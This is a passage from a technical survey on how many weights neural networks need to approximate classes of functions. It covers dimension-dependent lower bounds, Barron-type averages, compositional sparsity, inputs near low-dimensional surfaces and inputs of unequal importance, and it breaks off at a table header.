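This theorem establishes only that such a function exists, but we can also use Baire's theorem to prove that hard functions are generic within the Lipschitz class. Fix a rate p > 2/d, and let Γ_m be the set of Lipschitz functions that ReLU networks with W weights, in the best layout, approximate with error at most m·W^(−p) for every W. Γ_m is closed. Suppose it contained every member of the class within some distance of a function g. Then for a small enough δ > 0, it would contain both (1 − δ)g and (1 − δ)g + δh, for every h in the class.

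Subtracting the two networks for these functions gives a network with at most 2W weights that approximates δh with error at most 2m·W^(−p). Every h in the class could then be approximated with error of order W^(−p), which contradicts the bound from counting sign patterns. So Γ_m contains no ball, and the functions that can be approximated with error of order W^(−p) form a meagre set. Petersen and Voigtlaender also used Baire's theorem to obtain the single hard classifier in their bit bound.

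Generic hardness guarantees a large error only for infinitely many W. For infinitely many other W, the generic Lipschitz function can be approximated with error below 2^(−W). This is because functions that some ReLU network computes exactly come arbitrarily close to every member of the class. For any k, the functions with error below 2^(−W) for some W > k therefore form a dense open set, and the generic function belongs to all of these sets.

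By contrast, the random function from the diagonal cubes is hard at every small error with probability 1. The set of functions with this property is also meagre, so the property holds for almost all functions in the probabilistic sense but almost none in the topological sense. *Qualitative neural network approximation over R and C* (2022) notes that the twice continuously differentiable functions form a meagre set among the continuous ones. A statement about the generic function in the space of continuous functions may therefore apply to no smooth function.

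### Functions that people want to compute

The main objection is that the functions of practical interest form a tiny and special part of all functions. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argue this in *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?* (2017), on the grounds that the laws of physics favour features such as locality and symmetry. In general, a function that assigns every possible megapixel greyscale image a probability of showing a cat is a list of 256^1,000,000 numbers, yet networks with millions of weights classify images well.

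The objection is correct about the distributions above. With twenty inputs and N = 5, a typical coin-toss function takes far too many bits to write down as a formula, so any target with a short description is atypical. A short description does not guarantee a small network, since a short program may run for a very long time. But if the program also finishes quickly, a small network can simulate it step by step.

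*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this idea. It converts a circuit of elementary operations, such as addition, multiplication and taking a maximum, into a neural network whose size depends on the size of the circuit. One example is the function that gives the length of the shortest path between two points on a road map. With 20 junctions there are 190 possible roads, and their lengths are the function's inputs. If every length is between 0 and 1, the function belongs to the Lipschitz class.

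For that class, continuous weight selection requires 5^190 weights, or about 6 × 10^132, for an error below 0.1. But the standard algorithm for shortest paths needs only about 20³ = 8,000 updates. Each update replaces a distance with the smaller of that distance and the length of a detour through a third junction. A few ReLU units can do this exactly.

Smoothness alone therefore cannot identify which functions are hard for a network to approximate. Kratsios and colleagues compare √x with a typical path of Brownian motion, a model of random movement. The two are about equally rough by the usual measure. The classical theory suggests order ε^(−2) units for functions this rough, but order 1/ε units are enough for √x. Smoothness is a better guide for polynomial approximation. As Pinkus recounts, Bernstein proved in 1912 that if trigonometric polynomials approximate a periodic function at a certain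 rate, the function must have a corresponding number of derivatives.

The bounds still hold for the class as a whole despite this objection. If we know only that a target function's slopes are at most 1, we can't conclude that it is one of the exceptions that a small network can approximate. To guarantee that a small network is enough, we have to specify the structure that makes the target an exception.

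Some useful target functions also contain a large amount of arbitrary information. Fitting the answers to m unrelated yes-or-no questions is as hard as fitting m coin tosses. For 10^12 questions, a ReLU network typically needs about 500,000 weights if they are exact real numbers, and about 10^12 bits of storage whatever their precision. These requirements depend on the number of questions, which need not grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

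## How do the error measure and the constants change the dependence on dimension?

A lower bound of order ε^(−d/r) describes how the number of weights W grows as the permitted error ε shrinks, with the number of inputs d fixed. It does not show that W grows exponentially with d at a fixed error, because the constant factor may shrink with d as fast as ε^(−d/r) grows. The growth also depends on the error measure. Consider the class of functions whose gradient has length at most 1. For every d, each function in this class can be approximated by a constant with an average error of at most 0.32. For the same class, keeping the error below ½ at every point takes at least 2^d weights if the weights vary continuously with the function.

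### Constants that contain a d-th power

For ReLU networks with any weight selection, Yarotsky's 2017 proof ends with the bound

W ≥ c·(κ/(3ε))^(d/(2r)).

Here c is an absolute constant, and 1/κ is the largest value of any partial derivative, up to order r, of the bump function used in the proof. The factor multiplying ε^(−d/(2r)) in the bound is c·(κ/3)^(d/(2r)), which also depends exponentially on d. If ε is larger than κ/3, the bound decreases as d grows and is useless for large d.

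κ may also depend on d, since the proof fixes d before choosing the bump. If κ shrank like 1/d, every fixed error would eventually exceed κ/3. Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, raise the same problem with Maiorov's lower bounds for networks with one hidden layer. Those bounds apply only to sufficiently small errors, and how small may depend on d.

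Ni and colleagues removed the dependence of κ on d, as a step towards their theorem on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks. Their bump is a product ψ(x₁)·…·ψ(x_d), where ψ is a smooth function of one variable with values between 0 and 1. It equals 1 at 0 and vanishes outside [−½, ½]. A derivative of order at most r changes at most r of the factors, and the remaining factors are at most 1. So if M is the largest absolute value of ψ and its first r derivatives, no derivative of the bump up to order r exceeds M^r, whatever d is. This gives

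W ≥ c₀·(ε₀/ε)^(d/(2r)) whenever ε ≤ ε₀ = 1/(3·2^r·M^r).

ε₀ depends only on r. The bound holds for ReLU and for the activations max(0, t)^k, and c₀ depends only on k. For r = 2 and ε = ε₀/4, it doubles with every two added inputs.

The threshold ε₀ is small. For r = 2, ψ has to fall from 1 to 0 within a distance of ½ and be level at both ends, which forces M above 16 and ε₀ below 0.00033. This restriction comes from the proof rather than the class, because the number of weights grows exponentially with d at every error below 1. Every class of smoothness r contains F_d, the functions whose derivatives of all orders are at most 1, and approximating F_d to any error below 1 already takes order 2^(d/4) weights in a ReLU network. The bound of Ni and colleagues also shows that the base of the exponential increases as ε shrinks.

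### One number for a whole class

The Lipschitz class limits each partial derivative separately, so the gradient, the vector of all d partial derivatives, can be as long as √d. We instead consider functions with values between −1 and 1 whose gradient has Euclidean length at most 1 everywhere, so they change by at most 1 per unit of distance in any direction. We measure the error as the root mean square of f − g over the unit cube.

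By the Poincaré inequality, the mean of f, used as a constant approximation, has error at most 1/π, or about 0.32, for every d. To prove this, write f as a sum of products

cos(πK₁x₁)·cos(πK₂x₂)·…·cos(πK_dx_d),

where the K_j are whole numbers from 0 upwards and each product is scaled to have root mean square 1. These products are orthogonal, so the mean square of f is the sum of its squared coefficients a_K². Their partial derivatives are orthogonal too, and the mean square of the gradient's length is

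the sum over all K of π²·(K₁² + … + K_d²)·a_K².

This is at most 1. Every term except the constant one has K₁² + … + K_d² ≥ 1, so the squares of their coefficients add up to at most 1/π².

Keeping more terms reduces the error. If we keep every K with K₁² + … + K_d² ≤ m, the error is at most 1/(π√(m + 1)). With 100 inputs, m = 1 takes 101 coefficients and gives a bound of 0.23, m = 2 takes 5,051 and gives 0.18, and m = 10 takes about 2 × 10^13 and gives 0.096. For fixed m, the number of coefficients is of order d^m, and a network can compute each product with few weights because at most m of its factors are not constant. The number of weights is therefore polynomial in d for any fixed error ε, but the degree of the polynomial is about 1/(π²ε²), which rises quickly as ε shrinks.

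### The same class with uniform error

Now measure the error at the worst point. At each of the 2^d corners of the cube, place a cone

±max(0, ½ − the distance from x to the corner).

Any two corners are at least 1 apart, so the cones do not overlap. Their slope is 1, so their sum belongs to the class for every choice of signs. The arguments for the bump family apply without change. Reaching an error below ½ takes at least 2^d weights if the weights vary continuously with the function. If the weights can be chosen in any way, a ReLU network with W weights must satisfy 8W² + 9W ≥ 2^d. For 100 inputs, these bounds are about 1.3 × 10^30 and 4.0 × 10^14 weights.

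The cones barely affect the root-mean-square error. With 100 inputs, they fill about 2 × 10^(−70) of the cube's volume, so the constant 0 approximates each of these functions with a root-mean-square error below 10^(−35).

For smaller errors, a tighter packing gives a stronger bound. Choose as many points of the cube as possible with all distances at least 2ε, and put a cone of height ε at each. The balls of radius 2ε around these points cover the cube, since otherwise there would be room for another point. Each ball has volume less than (8.27ε/√d)^d, so there are more than

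(√d/(8.27ε))^d

cones. At a fixed ε this grows faster than exponentially in d. For ε = 0.1 and 100 inputs it is more than 10^108. The Lipschitz class contains all of these functions, so for large d it also needs far more continuously chosen weights than the earlier bound of 5^d, which is about 10^70 for 100 inputs.

### How steep the functions may be

Let S be the largest gradient norm that the class allows. For uniform error, the way the required number of parameters grows with d changes when S is of order 1/√d. Approximating f by its value at the centre of the cube gives an error of at most S√d/2, so if S√d tends to 0, this single parameter is enough for any fixed ε once d is large enough.

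If S = 1/√d, the number of weights needed for any error below ¼ is again exponential in d, because cones of slope 1/√d and height ¼ fit around exponentially many corners of the cube without overlapping. The cube has a set of at least 2^(0.18d) corners, any two of which differ in at least a quarter of their coordinates and are therefore at least √d/2 apart.

Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2013), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II*, found the same boundary for estimating the integral of f from its values at n points. The number of points needed grows exponentially with d unless S√d tends to 0. The function that equals S times the distance from x to the nearest sample point shows why. It is zero at every sample point, but unless n is exponentially large in d, it is at least a constant times S√d on most of the cube.

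For S = 1, the Poincaré inequality shows that the mean of f is a good approximation to f, but it does not show how to compute that mean. A deterministic method that only evaluates f needs exponentially many points to estimate it, though random sampling solves this problem.

With root-mean-square error, the functions can be much steeper before the number of weights needed becomes exponential in d. Suppose the class requires only that the root mean square of the gradient's length be at most S. Among the products of cosines, 2^d have every K_j equal to 0 or 1, and for these K₁² + … + K_d² is at most d. The class therefore contains every combination of them with root mean square at most S/(π√d). By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, if fewer than 2^d weights are used and they depend continuously on the target function, the error is at least S/(π√d) for some function in the class. This bound equals 1/π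 when S = √d. For a fixed S, it tends to 0 as d grows, which is consistent with the polynomial number of weights above.

### Networks with random hidden units

Hsu and colleagues located this transition for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, where the weights inside the units are random and only the output weights depend on the target. The inputs range over [−1,1]^d, and the error is again a root mean square.

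The number of units needed depends on Q(k), the number of points with whole-number coordinates within distance k of the origin in d dimensions. Hsu and colleagues proved that some function in the class needs at least

¼·Q(S/(18ε))

units, and that order (S⁶d²/ε⁶)·Q(2S/ε)² are enough for every function. Q(k) is polynomial in d for fixed k and polynomial in k for fixed d. The width is therefore polynomial in d if S/ε stays fixed, and exponential once S/ε reaches order √d.

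The lower bound uses N mutually orthogonal functions with root mean square 1. Hsu and colleagues use waves such as √2·sin(πK·x), where K has whole-number coordinates. The output weights can produce only linear combinations of the n hidden units, which span a space of at most n dimensions. The squared lengths of the N functions' projections onto this space add up to at most n, so the average squared error over the N functions is at least 1 − n/N.

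They also give an explicit hard function. With 100 inputs and S/ε = 126, it is

4√2·ε·sin(π(x₁ + … + x₅₀)).

A network with fewer than 2.5 × 10^28 random units fails to reach error ε with probability at least ½. This difficulty comes entirely from the random hidden weights. The function varies along only one direction, and a zigzag through its peaks has an error of about 0.85ε. If the hidden weights can be chosen instead, a network with 101 units can produce this zigzag.

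Safran and coauthors asked whether some function with S = 1 requires exponential width with one hidden layer but only polynomial width with two. The upper bound rules this out for root-mean-square error at a fixed ε, because one hidden layer of polynomial width is enough for every function with S = 1. Hsu and colleagues point out that this does not settle the question for uniform error.

### Average error when the dimension is fixed

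For a fixed d, measuring the average error instead of the uniform error does not improve the exponent of ε on the smoothness classes. Proving this for ReLU networks with arbitrary weight selection was an open problem that DeVore, Hanin and Petrova posed. The usual argument infers from a small uniform error that the network has the right sign at every bump, but a small average error allows some wrong signs.

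In *A general approximation lower bound in Lp norm*, Achour, Foucault and colleagues solved the problem by counting functions. Their proof uses the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, which is the largest number of points at which a network can place its outputs at least γ above or below fixed levels, in every combination. For ReLU networks with W parameters and depth L, a standard result bounds this dimension above by order W·L·log W.

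By a theorem of Mendelson, if the outputs lie in a fixed interval and the fat-shattering dimension at scale ε/32 is v, the network can produce at most 2^(C·v·log²(v/ε)) functions whose average distances from each other all exceed ε. The constant C depends only on the norm. A class of smoothness r contains 2^(c·ε^(−d/r)) functions at distances above 3ε. If the network approximates each of them to within ε, its approximations are still at least ε apart, so v must be at least of order ε^(−d/r), up to logarithms. For every L_p norm with finite p, Achour and colleagues obtain a worst-case error of at least order

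(W·L)^(−r/d)/(log W)^(3r/d),

which matches the known rates for uniform error up to the logarithms. (The network's outputs need not lie in a fixed interval, because cutting them off at the target's largest and smallest possible values can only reduce the error.)

For other classes of functions, the exponent does depend on the norm. Achour and colleagues consider functions from the cube to [0,1] that never decrease when an input increases. With a 0-to-1 step activation and d at least 2, no network of any size has a worst-case uniform error below ½ on this class. In the L_p norm, networks with two hidden layers achieve an error of order W^(−1/α) with α = max(d, (d − 1)p), up to a logarithmic factor in one borderline case, and this rate is optimal up to logarithms. With ten inputs, α is 10 for the mean absolute error (p = 1) and 18 for the root mean square error (p = 2). Monotone functions can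 jump along complicated surfaces, and a larger p gives more weight to errors near the jumps.

Siegel (2022), in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, determined the best rates when the class also limits derivatives only on average, for every pair of derivative norm and error norm for which the class is compact. When the error norm is the stricter of the two, a function can concentrate its variation in a few places, so Siegel had to develop a form of bit extraction that efficiently stores vectors with few nonzero entries. Deep networks again need far fewer parameters than classical methods, but only with weights that no short bit string can encode. Yang (2024), in *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions*, extended the upper bound to networks of any width and depth, with an error of order (width × depth)^(−2r/d) up to logarithmic factors.

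These rates hold for a fixed d, and their constants may depend on d. The functions with gradient length at most 1 are the case r = 1 in the paper by Achour and colleagues. For 100 inputs, the error of a ReLU network on this class cannot fall faster than W^(−0.02), up to logarithms. This exponent applies only as W tends to infinity, and approximating each function by a single constant already gives an error of 0.32.

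### Limiting each derivative or their sum

Averaging the error does not always remove the curse of dimensionality. In a remark to their 2009 theorem, Novak and Woźniakowski consider functions whose derivatives of every order each have root mean square at most 1, and they measure the error by its root mean square too. The number of measurements needed still grows exponentially with d.

The hard functions are again linear in sums of variables, but the sums have to be longer. The sum of twelve independent variables, each uniform on [0,1], has variance 1, and this is just enough to ensure that differentiating such a function never increases its root mean square. With fewer than 2^⌊d/12⌋ measurements, the worst-case error is therefore 1. (Novak and Woźniakowski use groups of four. The variance is then only ⅓, which is too small for this step, but the longer sums repair the proof.)

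The curse disappears if the class limits the sum of the squared derivatives instead of each derivative by itself. Kühn, Sickel and Ullrich (2013), in *Approximation numbers of Sobolev embeddings*, proved this for periodic functions and root-mean-square error. A periodic function is a sum of waves with frequency vectors K = (K₁, …, K_d), and limiting its derivatives amounts to requiring that

the sum over K of w(K)²·|c_K|² is at most 1,

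where c_K is the coefficient of the wave and the weight w(K) grows with the frequency. The best linear method keeps the waves with the smallest weights.

Kühn and colleagues compare three choices of w(K)². For fixed d and r they all describe the same smoothness, since each is at most a constant times any other, but the constant may depend on d. None of them leads to the curse at a fixed error, for any r > 0. They differ in weak tractability, which also rules out exponential cost when ε shrinks while d grows:

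| w(K)² | Weakly tractable? |
|---|---|
| (1 + \|K₁\| + … + \|K_d\|)^(2r) | exactly when r > 1 |
| (1 + K₁² + … + K_d²)^r | yes for r > 2, no for r ≤ 1, unresolved in between |
| 1 + \|K₁\|^(2r) + … + \|K_d\|^(2r) | never |

In the last row, all 3^d frequency vectors with entries −1, 0 and 1 have w(K)² at most 1 + d for every r. An error below 1/√(1 + d) therefore requires at least 3^d measurements, however smooth the functions are.

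The same paper shows that the usual rate can be misleading. Kühn and colleagues prove that the error on these classes with n measurements is of order n^(−r/d), with a constant that shrinks like a power of 1/d, but only for n exponentially large in d. In the first row of the table, the error for n up to 2^d falls only like a power of 1/log n, apart from a factor logarithmic in d.

*Weak and quasi-polynomial tractability of approximation of infinitely differentiable functions* (Vybíral, 2013) shows that a suitable limit on the derivatives can remove the curse of dimensionality for uniform error as well. Vybíral divides the largest absolute value of each partial derivative by β₁!·…·β_d!, where β_j is the number of times the derivative is taken with respect to x_j. For each order k, the results for all derivatives of that order must sum to at most 1. The Taylor polynomial of degree k at the centre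 of the unit cube then has error at most 2^(−k−1), since no coordinate is more than ½ from the centre. Degree 3 is enough for an error below 0.1, and a polynomial of that degree in 100 inputs has 176,851 coefficients. At a fixed error ε, the number of coefficients is polynomial in d, with a degree that grows only like ln(1/ε) as ε shrinks.

Vybíral's class excludes the functions that make F_d hard. For even d, the product of (x₁ + x₂ − 1), (x₃ + x₄ − 1) and so on has d first derivatives that each reach 1, so their sum is d. Vybíral also considers a milder restriction, which caps at 1 the derivatives of every order along lines through the centre. A Taylor polynomial with degree of order √d is then enough for a fixed error, so the number of coefficients grows more slowly than exponentially in d.

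The lower bounds in the following table hold for all architectures with continuous weight selection. Those in the first two rows also hold for ReLU networks with any weight selection. "Average" means root mean square.

| Target class | Error | Held fixed | Growth with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and partial derivatives up to order r at most 1 | uniform | r, ε < 1 | at least exponential |
| Gradient length at most 1 | uniform | ε < 1 | faster than exponential |
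| Gradient length at most 1 | average | ε | at most polynomial, of degree about 1/(π²ε²) |
| Average gradient length at most √d | average | ε < 1/π | at least exponential |
| Each derivative of every order at most 1 on average | average | ε < 1 | at least exponential |
| Periodic, with a limit on the sum of squared derivatives up to order r | average | r, ε | at most polynomial |
| Vybíral's weighted sums of derivatives at most 1 | uniform | ε | at most polynomial, of degree about log₂(1/ε) |

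## Which assumptions about the target functions make small networks sufficient?

Small networks are enough for several kinds of target functions, including averages of simple units, compositions of functions with few variables, functions whose inputs stay near a low-dimensional surface, and functions that hardly depend on most of their inputs. Each assumption can remove d from the exponent of 1/ε. But constants such as the steepness of an intermediate step or the length of a curve can still depend on d, and the number of weights W may then be exponential in d.

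### Averages of simple units

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, used the Fourier transform to measure how much a function oscillates. Write f as a superposition of waves, and let |f̂(ω)| be the strength of the wave with frequency vector ω = (ω₁, …, ω_d). On the unit cube, the measure is the Fourier moment

C_f = the integral of (|ω₁| + … + |ω_d|)·|f̂(ω)| over all ω.

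The waves need to add up to f only inside the cube. Barron proved that for every n and every probability distribution of the inputs, some network with one hidden layer of n sigmoid units has a root-mean-square error of at most C_f/√n. The network has W = (d + 2)n + 1 weights, so for fixed d and C_f the error is at most of order W^(−1/2), with the same exponent for every d.

The proof draws the units at random. It first picks a frequency ω with probability proportional to (|ω₁| + … + |ω_d|)·|f̂(ω)|. The wave with frequency ω must have amplitude C_f/(|ω₁| + … + |ω_d|) for the average over all picks to equal f up to a constant. As x moves through the cube, ω·x covers an interval of length |ω₁| + … + |ω_d|, so the rises and falls of the wave along this interval add up to at most C_f. Any such function of one variable is a constant plus an average of steps with heights between −C_f and C_f. Therefore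 f is also a constant plus an average of such steps, each depending on x only through some ω·x.

The mean of n independent draws of these steps has an expected squared error of at most C_f²/n, because averaging divides the variance of a single draw by n. Some choice of n steps must have an error no larger than this expectation. A steep sigmoid or a pair of ReLU units can approximate each step.

For the bell-shaped function exp(−(x₁² + … + x_d²)/2), C_f is about 0.8d, so with 100 inputs, about 640,000 units, or 65 million weights, guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Barron lists many other functions with moderate moments and shows, with explicit bounds, that sums, products and some compositions of such functions also have finite moments.

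For other functions, the moment grows exponentially with d. Barron notes that this is typical of functions that depend only on the distance from a point, although the bell-shaped function is an exception. If a function has continuous derivatives up to order ⌊d/2⌋ + 2, which is 52 for a hundred inputs, its moment is finite but can still be exponentially large.

Large moments are typical of Boolean functions, which equal 1 or −1 at each of the 2^d corners of the cube. Every such function has an extension to the cube with a moment of at most πd·2^(d/2), and for almost all of them, no extension has a moment smaller than this by more than a factor polynomial in d. If one did, Barron's theorem, applied to inputs drawn uniformly from the corners, would give a network with far fewer than 2^d weights that matches most of the signs. Counting the sign patterns that networks of this size can produce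 shows that this is impossible for almost all choices of signs.

Even for functions with a small moment, a network benefits from adapting its units to the target. Barron proved that for any n functions fixed in advance, there is a target with moment at most C that no linear combination of them can approximate with error below order (C/d)·n^(−1/d). There are exponentially many mutually orthogonal waves with equally long frequency vectors. A fixed set must include nearly all of them to approximate all such targets well, whereas a network can adapt its units to the ones in its target.

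Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, determined the exact exponents for the closely related Barron class of averages of single units, with activation max(0, t)^k instead of only ReLU. (Here k = 0 means a step and k = 1 means ReLU.) The smallest worst-case root-mean-square error with n units and bounded output weights is of order

n^(−1/2 − (2k+1)/(2d)),

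while the best linear method with n terms reaches only n^(−(2k+1)/(2d)). For ten inputs, halving the error multiplies n by the following factors:

| Activation | Network | Best linear method |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 3.5 | about 1,050,000 |
| max(0, t) | 2.9 | about 102 |
| max(0, t)² | 2.5 | 16 |

Units with similar weights compute almost the same function, so sampling the weights more evenly than independent draws gives a better rate than n^(−1/2). Siegel and Xu's lower bound uses a large collection of nearly orthogonal functions inside the class. It also shows that no method whose parameters vary continuously with the target can achieve a better exponent. For ReLU units, the same rate holds for the uniform error.

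Barron's theorem also leaves open how to find the units. Adding them one by one, always choosing the unit that reduces the error most, still achieves an error of order C_f/√n. But each step requires a search over d + 1 weights with many local optima, and Barron knew of no algorithm that provably completes this search in time polynomial in d.

### Functions built from functions of two variables

A function of eight variables may combine its inputs in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, and then combine the last two. This binary tree has seven nodes, each of which computes a function of two variables. Mhaskar, Poggio and coauthors proved that if every node has smoothness r, a network with the same tree structure needs a number of units of order

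(d − 1)·ε^(−2/r),

as Ni and colleagues state the result. For d = 8, r = 2 and ε = 0.01, this is 7 · 100 = 700. The general class of smoothness 2 in eight variables gives ε^(−d/r) = 100⁴, or 100 million, when the weights vary continuously with the target. Both figures leave out constant factors.

The network contains a small subnetwork for each node, and each subnetwork approximates a function of only two variables. Their errors accumulate on the way to the output. If every subnetwork has error δ and no node has a slope above 1 in either input, the error at a node is at most δ plus the errors of its two inputs. After three levels the error is at most δ + 2(δ + 2δ) = 7δ, and in general it is at most (d − 1)δ. Compensating for this accumulation multiplies the number of units by at most (d − 1)^(2/r), which is 7 in the example.

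With steeper nodes, the number of weights needed can again grow exponentially with the number of inputs, d. Suppose the nodes form a chain, each combining the previous result with one new input, and their slopes can reach 2. An error in the first node can then double at each of the d − 2 later nodes. The first node may contain independent bumps with a height of order 2^(−d), which the later nodes can amplify to a fixed height. The number of such bumps is of order 2^(2d/r), so with continuous weight selection, a network needs at least that many weights to approximate the whole class to a fixed error.

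The tree class contains every function of x₁ and x₂ with smoothness r, because the other nodes can pass a value on. W must therefore be at least of order ε^(−2/r) with continuous weight selection, and at least of order ε^(−1/r) for ReLU networks with any weight selection.

Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, allow the nodes to form any directed graph without cycles. They call a function compositionally sparse if the number of nodes is polynomial in d and each node has at most a constant number of inputs. If node v has d_v inputs and smoothness s_v, a network with the same graph needs a number of weights of order

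the sum over all nodes v of ε^(−d_v/s_v).

The node with the largest term dominates this sum, so a single node that combines all d inputs restores the exponent d/r. Approximation does not require knowing the graph, since one fully connected network with only polynomially more weights contains the sparse networks for all graphs of a given size.

### Efficiently computable functions

This definition leaves it unclear how many useful functions are compositionally sparse. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) acknowledges that the arguments from physics and neuroscience for expecting this structure in practical problems are not rigorous. In *Position* (2025), Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, including Poggio, argue from computer science instead. They prove that every function that a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, can compute in polynomial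 time is compositionally sparse.

Each step of a Turing machine changes its state according to a few symbols. One can therefore unroll a computation of T steps into a circuit of order T·log T logic gates and split any gate with many inputs into gates with two. The resulting circuit is a graph of the required kind. This standard construction from complexity theory is correct for functions of bits.

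Real inputs require more care. Danhofer and colleagues combine the circuit with the approximation theorem for compositional functions, but that theorem assumes smooth nodes, and the binary digits of a real number are not even continuous functions of that number. *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (Poggio and Xu, 2025) says that some earlier statements of these claims "may have been imprecise and thus potentially misleading". A later version, *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), replaces each gate directly with a small subnetwork. If the inputs have n bits each and the output has m bits, the network has a size polynomial in n + m and an error of at most 2^(−m).

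This network takes the digits of x as input instead of x, and a ReLU network cannot extract digits reliably near the points where they jump. To fix this, we can run 2d + 1 copies of the network, each rounding x to a slightly shifted grid, and take the median of their outputs. With suitable shifts, each coordinate is close to a jump in at most one copy. At least d + 1 copies are then accurate, so the median lies between two accurate values.

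A greater limitation is that the theorem fixes the number of inputs d. For any choice of signs for the 5^20 bumps in twenty dimensions, a program that contains the whole list of signs can look up the right one quickly. The resulting function therefore counts as efficiently computable, and the size of the list affects only the constant of the polynomial. As a result, the theorem does not distinguish the hardest functions in the bump family from easy ones. A conclusion about growth with d requires a family of functions, one for each d, that a single program computes in time polynomial in d as well. Poggio and Fraser's definition includes this condition. Kratsios and colleagues avoid the problem by counting the operations explicitly.

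With that condition the result is correct, but it is close to a restatement, because evaluating a network is an efficient computation. Poggio and Fraser note that compositional sparsity and computability in polynomial time are equivalent for Lipschitz functions. The result reduces the question of whether a small network exists to whether a fast algorithm exists. This helps when someone already knows a fast algorithm, as for shortest paths on a road map.

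### Finding the decomposition

The theorem does not help to find an algorithm when none is known, and a result from cryptography shows that finding one from examples can be infeasible. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali constructed functions in 1986 that are easy to compute with a short secret key, but whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits without the key. An efficient learner that predicted new outputs from examples could make this distinction, so no such learner exists. These functions are compositionally sparse and have small networks because they are easy to compute with the key, but no efficient training method can find those networks from inputs and outputs alone.

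Danhofer and colleagues accept this conclusion and list the discovery of the graph among their open questions. Poggio (2026) goes further in *A Perspective*, claiming that gradient-based optimisation avoids the curse of dimensionality because the number of parameters is not exponential. The cryptographic functions are a counterexample to that inference. Poggio's more careful claim is that a learner can train each node separately if the data include the intermediate results. This is plausible because each node has few inputs, but someone who can label the intermediate results already knows much of the decomposition.

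He also predicts that one can prune most of the weights in a transformer's feed-forward layers with little loss of accuracy. The prediction is testable, but it does not follow from the theorem, which shows only that a sparse network exists, not that training will produce one. *A Perspective* notes that training may need dense networks with many more parameters than the final function requires.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) also distinguishes between the existence of a compositional solution and its emergence in training. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026) measured the difference in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*. They built targets from functions of two variables, hid the graph of how they were combined from the learner, and varied the number of training examples. Ordinary fully connected networks and several methods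 that remove connections during training needed substantially more examples than networks whose connections matched the hidden graph.

Zhou and colleagues' own method gives each unit a position in a three-dimensional space, connects only units that are close together, and trains the positions along with the weights. Compared with fully connected networks, it reduced error, averaged over training-set sizes, by 20% for a four-level tree and by 56% for targets made of separate modules. Fully connected networks did better when a single function combined many inputs. They do not require a method to recover the graph, because different graphs can represent the same function, and no amount of data is then enough to distinguish them.

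### Inputs near a low-dimensional surface

One can also restrict the inputs instead of the target. The manifold assumption is that the inputs lie on or near a surface in the cube whose dimension k is much smaller than d. If the surface is a k-dimensional plane, a linear layer can compute k coordinates on it, and the exponent d/r becomes k/r.

For curved surfaces and Lipschitz targets, there is a simple construction. Choose points p₁, …, p_M on the surface so that every point of the surface is within δ of one of them, where the distance ‖x − y‖ is the sum of the differences in each coordinate. The network computes

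g(x) = the minimum over i of (f(p_i) + ‖x − p_i‖), minus δ.

Since f changes by at most ‖x − p_i‖ between p_i and x, each term in the minimum is at least f(x). The term for the nearest point is at most f(x) + 2δ, so subtracting δ from the minimum leaves an error of at most δ everywhere on the surface. An input at distance η from the surface adds at most 2η to the error. Each absolute difference takes two ReLU units, so the number of weights is of order d·M. Only the M values f(p_i) depend on the target, and they vary continuously with it.

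For a surface of dimension k, the number of points M is of order δ^(−k), and W depends on d only through a multiplying factor. A curve of length 1,000 in a cube with 100 inputs needs 5,000 points for an error of 0.1, and computing the distances to them takes about a million ReLU units. Bumps centred on the surface give a matching lower bound. If the surface contains P points that are at least 2ε apart, a network whose weights depend continuously on the target function needs at least P weights for an error below ε.

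The constant in front of δ^(−k) depends on the size of the surface and can be exponential in d. For example, a curve has dimension 1 but can wind through the centres of all 5^d cells of a grid. The whole bump family then fits on the curve, and an error below 0.1 again takes 5^d weights. The assumption must therefore limit the length or area of the surface as well as its dimension.

Danhofer and colleagues treat the manifold assumption as an alternative explanation for the success of deep networks. They note that the map from the inputs to coordinates on the manifold may be hard to find, and that real data often deviate from an ideal manifold. They also discuss multi-index models, in which the target depends on x only through k linear combinations of the inputs. Approximating such a target takes kd weights to compute the combinations, plus a network for a function of k variables.

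### Inputs of unequal importance

A target may depend on all d inputs but only slightly on most of them. Suppose its slope along the j-th axis is at most 2^(−j). Fixing every input after the third at ½ changes the target by at most (1/16 + 1/32 + …)/2 = 0.0625. The same minimum formula, with each coordinate difference multiplied by its slope limit, then approximates the remaining function of three inputs to within 0.0375, using a grid of 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 points. A few thousand ReLU units are therefore enough to approximate the target to within 0.1 for every d.

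More generally, the number of weights needed for a fixed error does not grow with the number of inputs d if the limits on the target function's slope in each input have a finite sum. If the limit for the jth input falls only like 1/j, the number of weights grows exponentially with d. The limits for the last d/2 inputs are then all at least 1/d, and non-overlapping cones of height 1/16 fit around 2^(0.09d) corners of the cube that differ only in these inputs. An error below 1/16 therefore requires at least 2^(0.09d) weights if the weights depend continuously on the target function.

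Novak and Woźniakowski (2010), in *Tractability of Approximating Multivariate Linear Functionals*, study functions with mixed smoothness whose inputs differ in importance. Mixed smoothness limits derivatives that involve several variables at once, such as the one taken once with respect to every input. Novak and Woźniakowski estimate a single number, such as the integral of f, from values of f. Without weights for the importance of each input, every problem of the type they consider suffers from the curse of dimensionality, except those where one value of f gives the answer.

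They then give the j-th input a weight γ_j and require the mean square of each mixed derivative to be at most the product of the weights of the inputs it involves. For integration, they quote exact conditions:

| Condition on the weights | Function values needed | If γ_j = j^(−β) |
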